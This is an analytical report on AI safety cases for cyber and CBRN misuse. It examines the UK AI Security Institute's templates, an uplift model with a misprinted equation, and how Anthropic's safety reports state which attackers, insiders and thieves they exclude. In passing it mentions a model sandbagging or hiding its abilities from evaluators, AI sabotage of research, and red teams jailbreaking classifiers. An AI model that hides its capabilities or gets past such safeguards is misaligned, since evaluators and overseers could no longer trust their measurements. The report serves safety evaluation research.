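The template treats C2.x as logically true, with no need for evidence, because it takes novel attacks to be all those that are not conventional. But its definitions leave some attacks out. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel one is a possible future attack that uses speculative AI capabilities and a method nobody yet knows. Neither definition covers an attack that uses a technique researchers have published but no attacker has tried, or one that uses a new method people invent without AI.

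The remedy is to define a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional. C2.x is then true by definition. Attacks that previously fit neither category now belong to the branch on novel attacks, so the developer's monitoring has to cover them.

C5.x and C8.x are different because they could be false however carefully the author defines the terms. C5.x states that the proxy tasks are adequate if the evaluators chose good tasks and good pass marks. But adequacy could also depend on how skills interact. According to one of the template's own defeaters, interactions may cause combined scores to understate what the system can do in a real attack.

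C8.x states that a test can understate a system's ability for only two important reasons. Either the system deliberately performs badly, which is called sandbagging, or the evaluators do less to improve its results than they could reasonably have foreseen an attacker doing. Neither reason covers an attacker who later invents a technique that nobody could have foreseen. Such an attacker is likely to be highly skilled, and the developer may already have left that group untested.

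### Scope limits and defeaters in the diagram

Goemans and colleagues do show some of the template's limits in the diagram, by drawing nodes for claims outside its scope. These include the objective for the whole system and separate claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and about loss of control. Another node contains the claim that these risk areas are complete and that their combined risk is acceptable. A reader can therefore see that the cyber argument alone does not show that the system is safe. But none of the nodes that exclude these subjects also excludes a type of attacker, or records that the developer did not test for help to a well-resourced state.

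The diagram also names eight defeaters, three of which are especially relevant to skilled attackers:

- Governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.
- People who find ways to make a released model more capable may not disclose them.
- States may improve a model with private data, such as their own database of vulnerabilities, that the evaluators do not have.

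Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities on the first and setting cautious pass marks to allow for the other two. They leave the full answers to whoever writes a real safety case.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top one. In GSN, assumptions are inherited downward, so doubt about one does not reach the main claim in this way. An explicit assumption in Assurance 2.0 does not remove support either, because Bloomfield and Rushby allow a finished argument to rest on one. The claim about cyber risk therefore stands if C8.x remains an assumption, but if a reviewer attaches the defeater "Attackers may find techniques that the evaluators could not foresee" to C8.x, the claim loses its support until someone answers it.

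### The 2025 checklist

Barrett, Fox and colleagues drew up a checklist to help developers find more defeaters. Its 19 entries fall into four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive bias. One entry is a check that authors use key terms consistently. Its example is an argument in which "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the claims supporting them.

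Two entries concern attackers directly. One covers unknown capabilities, such as those of a sophisticated attacker with undisclosed AI tools. The other covers unknown types of user, such as insiders, organised criminals and persistent attackers with little skill. These entries are more specific than the single "malicious intent" subtype in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy. But a developer can consider these attackers and tick both entries without stating in the main claim which of them the argument leaves out.

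The same researchers estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, play experts and revise their answers over several rounds. Seven defeaters received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from evaluators who fine-tune it, received 19%. Ten runs gave similar results, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that the numbers are right. The researchers expected further work on a real safety case to deal with most of the defeaters.

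Another item on the checklist is whether the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible. Suppose a power company's security case assumes that only a well-resourced state could find an unknown flaw in its control software, while an AI developer has tested only whether its model helps non-experts. Neither case covers a criminal group of experienced hackers that uses the model to find such a flaw. The power company could discover this gap by comparing the two cases. However, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases they could use in this way.

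## An example safety case for safeguards against AI misuse

In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and several collaborators published a worked example of a safety case for an AI assistant that could help people cause serious harm if it had no safeguards. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had earlier helped write the cyber template, which covers only models too weak to help attackers. In the newer example, the developer argues instead that safeguards make misuse too slow and troublesome to add much risk.

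The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists Redwood Research, MATS and MIT as collaborators. The developer and the assistant are hypothetical. The attacker is a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards include training the model to refuse to help, monitoring conversations, banning accounts and quickly fixing any weaknesses found.

The main claim mentions no attackers, but all the measurements beneath it concern novices. The conclusion about everyone else therefore depends on C1, one claim near the top.

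### The main claim and its branches

| Claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not increase risk through a class of risk pathways, X, above a threshold T | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | The assistant can push risk in class X above T only by raising the risk in one pathway, Y | Expert assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| C2 | If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the assistant does not pose a risk above T through Y | The safeguard evaluation, the uplift model and a promise to correct problems within a month |
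| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, throughout the deployment | The developer's commitments and a statement about outsiders |

A risk pathway is one route from misuse to harm. C1 narrows the argument from a class of routes to Y, in which novices use the assistant to make a pathogen. C2 holds only while the safeguards are in place, and C3 is the claim that they will be in place.

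Most of the technical work supports C2. The developer has to show that its evaluations give a conservative limit on the risk one month ahead, one that errs towards overstating the risk. It also has to show that this limit is below T and that the developer will correct the deployment within a month if the estimate rises above T.

The researchers wrote the argument as an indented list of claims and evidence. The list has no counterpart to GSN's assumption and context elements or to CAE's side-claims, so an author has to put a scope limit in the wording of a claim, enter it as evidence or leave it outside the argument. The researchers mostly did the last two.

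### Testing the safeguards

The developer first assembles a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need along the pathway. It then pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, and records how long they take. The developer uses these times to plot a curve of the total time needed to get answers to a given number of requests. It tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause an attacker.

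The developer hires some members of the red team as contractors for their skill at evading safeguards. Others are members of the public, paid through a bug bounty for the weaknesses they find. Contractors earn a bonus for success and should own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might want the safeguards to pass.

Several choices make the test harder on the safeguards than real misuse by novices would be. Red team members are more competent on average than novices and have at least the same resources. They can also work through the requests in any order, whereas a novice needs the answers in the order the work requires. If the red team is slow, novices should therefore be slower.

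The researchers claim only that red team members outperform novices, and the evidence about hiring and pay supports this. The comparison gives no information about attackers who are better than the red team. A state programme with its own AI specialists, for example, might get past the safeguards much faster than the contractors did.

The design accounts for skilled people who help novices without attacking anyone themselves. People who discover jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, may share them. Red team members can therefore use anything a novice could find or buy, and the developer keeps testing after release.

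The researchers also simulate a sudden failure, in which a jailbreak that works on almost any request becomes public. In their illustration, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still need time to do the work, so a developer that responds within one month has time to spare. The researchers call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. The safety margin depends partly on novices being slow. An expert with only one step left could use the same jailbreak and finish long before the month is over.

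### The uplift model

The uplift model turns the red team's results into an estimate of extra harm per year. It has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How the time t that attackers invest varies between attempts | Experts on the threat |
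| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the assistant and no safeguards | The same experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards | The same experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

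The developer needs one more curve, p_post(t), which gives the chance of success when the assistant has safeguards. The researchers obtain it by delaying the curve for the assistant without safeguards:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day and needs 30 answers. With no safeguards, this takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would otherwise have had on day 10.

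The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage per success and by the average chance of success. Uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant:

> R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
>
> R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
>
> U = R_post − R_none

This measure counts any increase in the chance of success for attackers at any skill level, unlike the tier-based definition in the cyber template. The equations would work equally well for experts if someone supplied inputs for that group.

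### An error in the second equation

The equation for R_none above differs from the paper's Equation 2, which uses p_pre where it should use p_none. The published equation therefore calculates the risk with no assistant from the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. The list of inputs defines p_none correctly, but no equation uses it. Using p_pre is almost certainly a notation error, since the text describes uplift as the risk that the assistant adds.

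Getting past safeguards takes time, and having more time does not reduce an attacker's chance of success, so p_post can never be higher than p_pre. Anyone who copies the formula with this slip will therefore get an uplift of zero or less for every possible assistant, and every assistant will pass any threshold above zero.

In an invented example, people make 100 attempts a year, with an average chance of success of 0.1% with no assistant, 0.2% with the safeguarded assistant and 1% with an unprotected one. The correct formula gives 100 × (0.2% − 0.1%) = 0.1 extra successes a year. The printed formula gives 100 × (0.2% − 1%) = −0.8. Reversing the sign gives the harm that the safeguards prevent, which is useful to know but is not the uplift.

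Even the corrected model can produce a negative uplift. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers save, p_post falls below p_none, which would mean that access to the assistant made the novice worse at the task. A real novice would probably give up on the assistant and carry on without it, so the true uplift would be about zero. If a developer leaves the negative values in, they can cancel out positive uplift from attempts of other lengths.

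### Where the limits on attackers appear

| Place in the document | What it states | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | A novice actor has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 | Experts, and anyone with more money |
| Vocabulary table | An attempt lasts more than two weeks | Anyone who can finish sooner |
| Claim under C2 | Red team members are more competent on average than novices | Attackers more skilled than the red team |
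| Evidence under C2 | Nobody who might poison the model would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens | People who poison the model for their own use |
| Evidence under C3 | Nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards | People who steal the model, and insiders |

The definition of a novice is at least specific. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers cannot check whether a test is realistic unless they have described the attacker it represents. He proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. The vocabulary table covers experience, money and time, so an evaluator could use it to choose participants for a trial.

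Attackers with more experience do not always have more money. Zhang cites a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, whose second-lowest tier is a person proficient in information security who has a few weeks and up to $10,000. Under the vocabulary table's wording, an expert with the same budget would meet the novice's financial limit but not the experience limit. The novice in the safety case has up to 30 times as much money as the non-expert in the cyber template, so results for one do not apply to the other.

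The researchers assume that a novice must work on the pathway for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm through it. That may be true of a novice working alone, but AI assistants could shorten the work as they improve. The researchers' model would then fail to count the quickest and most dangerous attempts.

Everything the argument establishes about people other than novices depends on C1. The executive summary's version of C1 mentions novices, while the version in the full argument refers only to "pathway Y". Usually a summary omits a limit that the full document contains, but here a reviewer who skips the summary misses the reference to novices in C1.

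C1 is still better than an unsupported assumption, because it is a claim and a reviewer can ask for evidence. The evidence given is "Expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results". For C1 to be true, those experts must have considered how the assistant could help a trained microbiologist or a state laboratory, and concluded that this help would not push the risk above the threshold. The argument has no sub-claim about either actor, so readers can't tell whether the experts did this.

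Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety researchers at the University of York, criticise the same pattern in the cyber template in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The template cites evidence for its claim about novel attacks but gives no argument connecting the two. In C1, the missing argument would have to address each type of attacker separately. It would also have to overcome a difficulty that Zhang takes from the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

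### Two exclusions entered as evidence

The statements about poisoning and about removing safeguards are judgements about what other people want and can do. In GSN, each would be a goal or an assumption, but in this argument they have the same label as test results.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model later behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The researchers dismiss this threat because they see no plausible reason for a poisoner to help novices make pathogens. Their reasoning depends on the safety case covering only novices, because a group with the skill to poison a model might do it to help its own scientists. An author who extended the safety case to skilled attackers would need a new reason for setting poisoning aside.

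The statement about removing safeguards has a gap even for novices. The developer's commitments cover what the company decides to do, and the statement covers people outside the company. Neither covers an employee who disables the safeguards against company policy or passes a copy of the model to someone else.

The judgement about outsiders also holds only for a model that the developer runs on its own computers. Zhang points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can switch off external monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing. C3 would therefore be false for an open-weight model. The researchers state in their discussion that the example covers only safeguards on a hosted service.

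### Adding skilled attackers to the sum

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year and that the safeguarded assistant raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. Skilled attackers make five attempts a year, but their chance rises from 2% to 6%. For simplicity, every success does the same damage, and the threshold is 0.15 extra successes a year.

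| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance without the assistant | Chance with the assistant | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Skilled | 5 | 2% | 6% | 0.2 |
| All | 105 | | | 0.3 |

The total for novices is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.15, but the total for all attackers is 0.3, twice the threshold. C1 is false because the assistant can exceed the threshold through skilled attackers alone. C2 is still true because it concerns only novices. A developer who measured novices carefully but relied on a mistaken expert judgement for C1 would conclude that the assistant was safe enough.

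The result depends heavily on the number of skilled attempts. Each one adds 0.04 expected successes, and the novices' attempts leave only 0.05 before the limit is reached. The assistant therefore passes with one skilled attempt a year, for a total of 0.14, but fails with two, for a total of 0.18. Nobody is likely to know the real number of skilled attempts that precisely, which is a reason to state the assumed number where readers can dispute it.

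A smaller effect reveals a weakness in the logic. Suppose the assistant raises the skilled attackers' chance of success from 2% to only 4%, which adds 0.1 successes. Neither skilled attackers nor novices now exceed the threshold alone, but together they add 0.2 successes, which does exceed it. An expert could then reasonably accept C1, because risk passes the threshold only when the novice pathway is included. C2 and C3 can also be true, even though the main claim is false.

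The three branches therefore support C0 only with the added premise that the risk from all other pathways is negligible or that the developer has subtracted it from the threshold for Y. The whole-airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed had the same kind of gap between its regions and the whole airspace. A developer could close the gap in this safety case by giving each pathway a share of T and adding up the shares.

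Safeguards may also work less well against skilled attackers than the novice figures suggest. The red team measures the time needed to obtain many answers, and the delay grows with the number of requests. The researchers say their kind of safety case is hard to justify when someone can cause significant harm with only a few requests. This applies to a specialist who needs help with a single difficult step, whom the safeguards might delay by days when they would delay a novice by months.

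### The modelling assumptions

The researchers do not hide the model's simplifications. They number six assumptions behind it and describe them as "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". In shortened form, the assumptions are:

1. Novices can succeed through this pathway only by spending at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
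3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. With safeguards in place, novices make the same requests in the same order but spend longer on them.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and would not benefit much from more.

The simulation of a sudden jailbreak makes three more assumptions. The first is that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had any. The second is that a user's progress depends only on their current chance of success and on the assistant. The third is that the release of a jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts.

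The argument refers to both sets by number and includes the claim that they are conservative, with "Expert assessment" as the evidence. This improves on the unsupported completeness claims in the cyber template. It also means that someone is supposed to validate the assumptions, which the GSN standard does not require. As with C1, however, a reader learns that experts approved the assumptions but not why.

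The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is the hardest to defend. People who would never have tried to make a pathogen might do so once an assistant offers to help. Suppose that attempts by novices rise from 100 to 200 a year and that their chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, as before. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.1 without the assistant and 0.4 with it, so the true uplift is 0.3.

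A developer who wants to be conservative might set a to the higher figure, 200. The model then gives 200 × (0.2% − 0.1%) = 0.2, which is still too low, because multiplying the baseline by the same a inflates it. The developer would have to enter 300 to get the right answer. The assumption can be made conservative, as the researchers say, but not just by choosing the worst plausible number of attempts.

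Murray and colleagues let this number, the chance of success and the damage vary in their models of cyberattacks, and found that no single factor dominated the uplift. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attempts than about probabilities. Those results concern cybercrime and may not apply to pathogens, but they suggest that holding this number fixed hides one of the largest uncertainties. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their models leave out the delay caused by safeguards, which the misuse example measures.

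The researchers also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and warn that overly conservative estimates could burden companies with false alarms. They add that the argument is harder to make when a class of harm has many routes, because the test requests must represent all of them. The AI Security Institute describes the example as "a concrete pathway—though not the only pathway" and expects other developers to adapt it to different threats. An author who adapts it for skilled attackers could keep most of the structure but would need new values for almost every input.

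### Measurements of novices and a sum over all attackers

Those values would be hard to find because researchers have mostly measured novices. An uplift trial estimates both numbers in the subtraction by having one group work with the model and a control group work without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search.

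*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports one of the largest evaluations of this kind, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. 527 people without expertise wrote attack plans, and 67 experts graded them. The developer added safeguards before wider release, most notably after the results for radiological weapons. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores measure how much better a plan looks to an expert, and someone still has to judge what that implies for p_none and p_post. The experts only graded plans, so the study does not estimate how much the model would have helped them.

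Many evaluations don't aim to measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that safety evaluations emphasise fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red teams, and argue that developers should also measure this added ability. For example, a benchmark score can show that a model knows a lot about viruses without showing how far a virologist could get with a textbook instead.

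Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula that covers more than one kind of attacker. For each attack pathway j, they multiply the number of attempts N, the chance of success P and the harm per success h. They subtract the result without AI from the result with AI, then add up the differences:

> Extra harm = Σ over all j of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

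The uplift model corresponds to one term of this sum with N and h held fixed. The invented figures above for novices and skilled attackers are two terms. The formula also gives the correct answer when the assistant attracts new attackers, because N can differ between the two sides of the subtraction. An author can still omit some attackers by leaving out a pathway, but a reader can check the list of terms, whereas a vocabulary table that defines only "novice" doesn't show which other attackers there might be.

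The numbers the formula needs are still hard to obtain. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cybersecurity calculation as their own illustrative estimates. For biological weapons, they found the available evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. The misuse example is about a pathogen, so a developer who followed it today would have to rely on expert judgement for most of the calculation.

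The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore documents inspired by safety cases, as well as structured ways to turn safeguard test results into estimates of the remaining risk.

### Stating the threat actor in the requirement

The UK AI Security Institute had already advised developers to name the attackers they have in mind. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan justify the conclusion. The misuse safety case is a detailed example of the last step.

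For the first step, the institute suggests turning a rule from the company's policies into a requirement, and adds that it is "valuable" to include the threat actors considered and any assumptions made. Zhang wants developers to settle their description of the attacker before they run an evaluation, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that they cannot adjust the description to suit the results.

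The institute's own illustration omits the threat actor. It turns a ban on using a model for malicious cyberattacks into the requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" carry out such attacks. Taken literally, "users" includes intelligence services, and no developer could show that its safeguards would stop all of them. A version that followed the institute's advice might read:

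> Safeguards must prevent people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 from using the model to carry out malicious cyberattacks.

The developer can test this requirement, and a reader can see that it does not cover professional hackers. The misuse safety case follows the advice only in part. It defines its attackers and numbers its modelling assumptions, but C0, the claim a decision-maker is most likely to read, includes neither the definition nor the assumptions.

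The institute states that the principles do not cover security measures against theft of the model. A developer who followed them exactly could finish all five steps without examining the statement, entered as evidence under C3, that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. Using it is voluntary, so the developer of a real model decides whether to tell the public which attackers the model's safeguards are meant to stop.

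## How AI developers' published safety reports state which attackers are excluded

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an argument much like the hypothetical developer's. Opus 4 was the company's first model with the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a deployment standard against misuse of the model and a security standard against theft of its weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but could not rule out that it did.

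Readers have to piece the argument together from three documents that Anthropic published in 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* sets both standards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes the measures taken to meet them, and *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* argues that the deployment safeguards are sufficient. All three are in ordinary prose, with no GSN or CAE diagram, so a scope limit can appear anywhere from an abstract to a footnote.

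### Misusers with basic technical training

Anthropic's policy requires both ASL-3 standards once a model can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The deployment safeguards have to stop these misusers. A separate, higher threshold covers models that would substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected that threshold to require a stronger standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. Both thresholds appear in one table, so readers can easily see that ASL-3 is about less skilled misusers.

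The Deployment Safeguards Report narrows the group further by assuming that a misuser needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that they want the kind of weapon for which Anthropic built its classifiers. These classifiers are models that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. According to a footnote in the companion report on the protections, they initially dealt only with biological weapons. Someone trying to make a radiological weapon would therefore have met only the older protections, such as the model's training to refuse, although the argument's conclusion covers CBRN misuse in general.

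Anthropic puts a version of both limits in the executive summary, where it says that protection is lower against threats that need little guidance or involve other approaches to CBRN weapons. It supports the first assumption with advice from biosecurity specialists, who said that AI would contribute to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. However, Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check how well the specialists' advice supports the assumption.

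The largest test in the report was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. As in the hypothetical case, these results are evidence about novices but not about a state's specialists. The test also used earlier classifiers, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller and covered biological weapons, and Anthropic warns that the deployed system might be less robust.

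### Attackers outside the security standard

The security standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes these attackers:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack using unknown software flaws
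- insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it
- insiders whom a state has compromised

How much of this a reader learns depends on where they look.

| Place | What Anthropic writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the protections report | Security measures protect the weights against "non-state threat actors" | The excluded non-state groups and insiders |
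| Section on threat actors in the same report | Nation-state attackers, other highly advanced attackers and two kinds of insider are out of scope | The reason, and the definition of a "sophisticated" insider |
| Appendix quoting the policy | Programmes that target the company and about ten other groups are out of scope, with the reason | The excluded insiders |
| Footnote to the appendix | Definitions of "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders, and the exclusion of the second kind | The other excluded groups |
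| Deployment Safeguards Report | Theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers" | Who the remaining attackers are |

The abstract is inaccurate in both directions. The standard does not cover every non-state attacker, and it does cover some attacks by state-sponsored groups.

"Sophisticated insider" is also misleading, because the footnote defines the term by access rather than skill. It includes an engineer of ordinary ability who can request temporary access to the weights, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as basic. Graydon advised authors against defined terms whose ordinary meaning might mislead. Someone who reads only the section on threat actors will probably think the exclusion is about trained spies, when it covers the employees who handle the model.

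Anthropic does have defences against the attackers it excludes. An employee who needs the model weights must get a second person's approval, and the company has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Both measures would hinder theft by an engineer or a state's hackers, but Anthropic does not claim that they would prevent it.

### What theft does to the misuse claim

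Anthropic runs its classifiers and monitoring on systems it controls. In the protections report, Anthropic explains that someone who stole the model could run it elsewhere without these safeguards and have the long, unrestricted conversations that its weapons scenarios require. The claim that the safeguards obstruct misuse therefore assumes that nobody steals the model.

The security standard supports that assumption only for the attackers it covers, so every attacker excluded from the security claim is also an exception to the misuse claim. If a state programme that targets Anthropic takes a copy of the model, the safeguards do nothing to stop misuse by the programme or by anyone who later receives the copy, including the novices Anthropic built them to stop.

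The Deployment Safeguards Report considers theft in two of its seven versions of the threat. In one, the person who wants a weapon steals the weights. In the other, a thief makes an unprotected version of the model widely available and somebody else uses it. Anthropic considers both unlikely because of its security controls. It adds that the thief in the second version would have to distribute the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. Neither passage repeats the list of excluded attackers. SCSC's rules for module interfaces would have required an author who published the security claim for use in another argument to list its limits in full.

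The policy excludes state programmes and the most capable non-state groups because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is better than a GSN assumption because it comes with a planned check. Anthropic reported that it had determined Opus 4 did not require ASL-4 protections.

The reason is convincing if the thief keeps the model, because a state laboratory with its own experts gains little from a system that mainly helps people with undergraduate degrees. It does not cover a thief who sells or publishes the weights, because the danger then depends on how much the model helps the recipients. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with undergraduate degrees. Most states have little motive to give strangers a model that helps with weapons, but a well-funded criminal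 group might sell it, and someone else could steal the thief's copy.

Anthropic promised to reassess the argument at least once a year and published a list of changes to watch for. The list includes leaked credentials, public jailbreaks and the number of potential threat actors. It does not include the security of the weights, which is audited separately, although two versions of the threat depend on that security.

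### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic widened its policy's insider exclusion in the month it released Opus 4. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective from 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. The policy's main text still lists "internal employees" as in scope and gives the exception in a footnote.

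Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in the update log on its policy page. The edit was small, but it meant the company no longer claimed to be highly protected against the employees with the most direct access to the weights.

The policy's changelog gives the reasons. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thinks a jailbreak that works on nearly any question is more likely to lead to this than theft is. Anthropic adds that few employees could steal the model. The security standard also applies to models that can automate AI research, but the main concern with those models is sabotage by the AI itself, which generally does not depend on theft.

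The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete, because it ignores how long each problem lasts. Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak within ten days, and expected highly effective public ones to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. Nobody can reliably recall a published copy of the weights. If such a copy stayed dangerous for three years (1,095 days) and the chance of an insider leak were 1% a year, leaks would add an average of about 11 days of exposure for each year of operation, far fewer than jailbreaks might. At 7%, they would add about 77 days, more than the upper figure for jailbreaks. Those two probabilities are invented, and Anthropic published none, so readers cannot tell how much room for error the argument has.

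### The 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, describes the argument that a developer should be able to make and "what sorts of actors it should address", and no longer defines future protections as lists of controls. For three of its four capability thresholds, the recommended argument is about people who misuse or steal the model.

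| Capability | Attackers in the recommended claim | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individual users and relatively small teams | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
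| Automated research in key fields, including AI | All users, including teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the highest access | Pursue ambitious security research and monitor internal AI development |

The policy now presents attackers more clearly than in 2025, when the misuse claim was in one document and the exclusions from the security claim were in others. Each recommended claim in the table covers harm "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights", so a reader sees both routes at once. The claim for automated research also extends to a company's chief executive.

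But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's own promises are in the column with its plan, which names no attackers in either of the weapons rows. That column refers to the ASL-3 protections and links to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement. The insider exclusion now appears only in the changelog at the back of the policy, so the older limits are harder to find.

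The two columns also differ in strength. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the recommended standard for known kinds of weapon. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. The recommended argument for those would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, but the company's plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

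The recommendations also contain a new exclusion. Developers would need security against the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the recommendations. Two developers in such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The safety claim would then depend on a judgement that the regime is credible.

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports under the policy. Its February 2026 report discusses weight security alongside classifiers and access controls in the chapter on known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Readers can therefore see that the misuse argument depends on the security measures, which the 2025 report mentioned only briefly.

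Anthropic's view of state programmes has also changed. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that "the raw capabilities of frontier AI models" could accelerate them. A thief would get those capabilities. The 2025 exclusion assumed that the model was of little use to such programmes, so Anthropic could not reuse the exclusion for a newer model without testing that assumption again. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, a restriction that also applies to state users of the service but would not affect a stolen copy.

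### Contractors without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure involving people whom neither list of attackers had singled out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's weapons scenarios.

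The 2025 argument covered trusted customers whom Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers, but none of its seven versions of the threat mentioned contractors. Anthropic had also promised to inventory its deployed models and check that the classifiers remained available. If the inventory had covered the feedback platforms, it should have revealed the problem. The people who operated the system could have checked the facts, as with the false statements about the Nimrod's dry bay. The number of exchanges shows that the safeguards had a large gap even without a thief or a jailbreak, though not that anyone tried to make a weapon.

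Outside reviewers also criticised how the August report treated cyberattacks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyberattacks have no chapter, formal rating or threshold, even though they caused more of the report's changes than anything else. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

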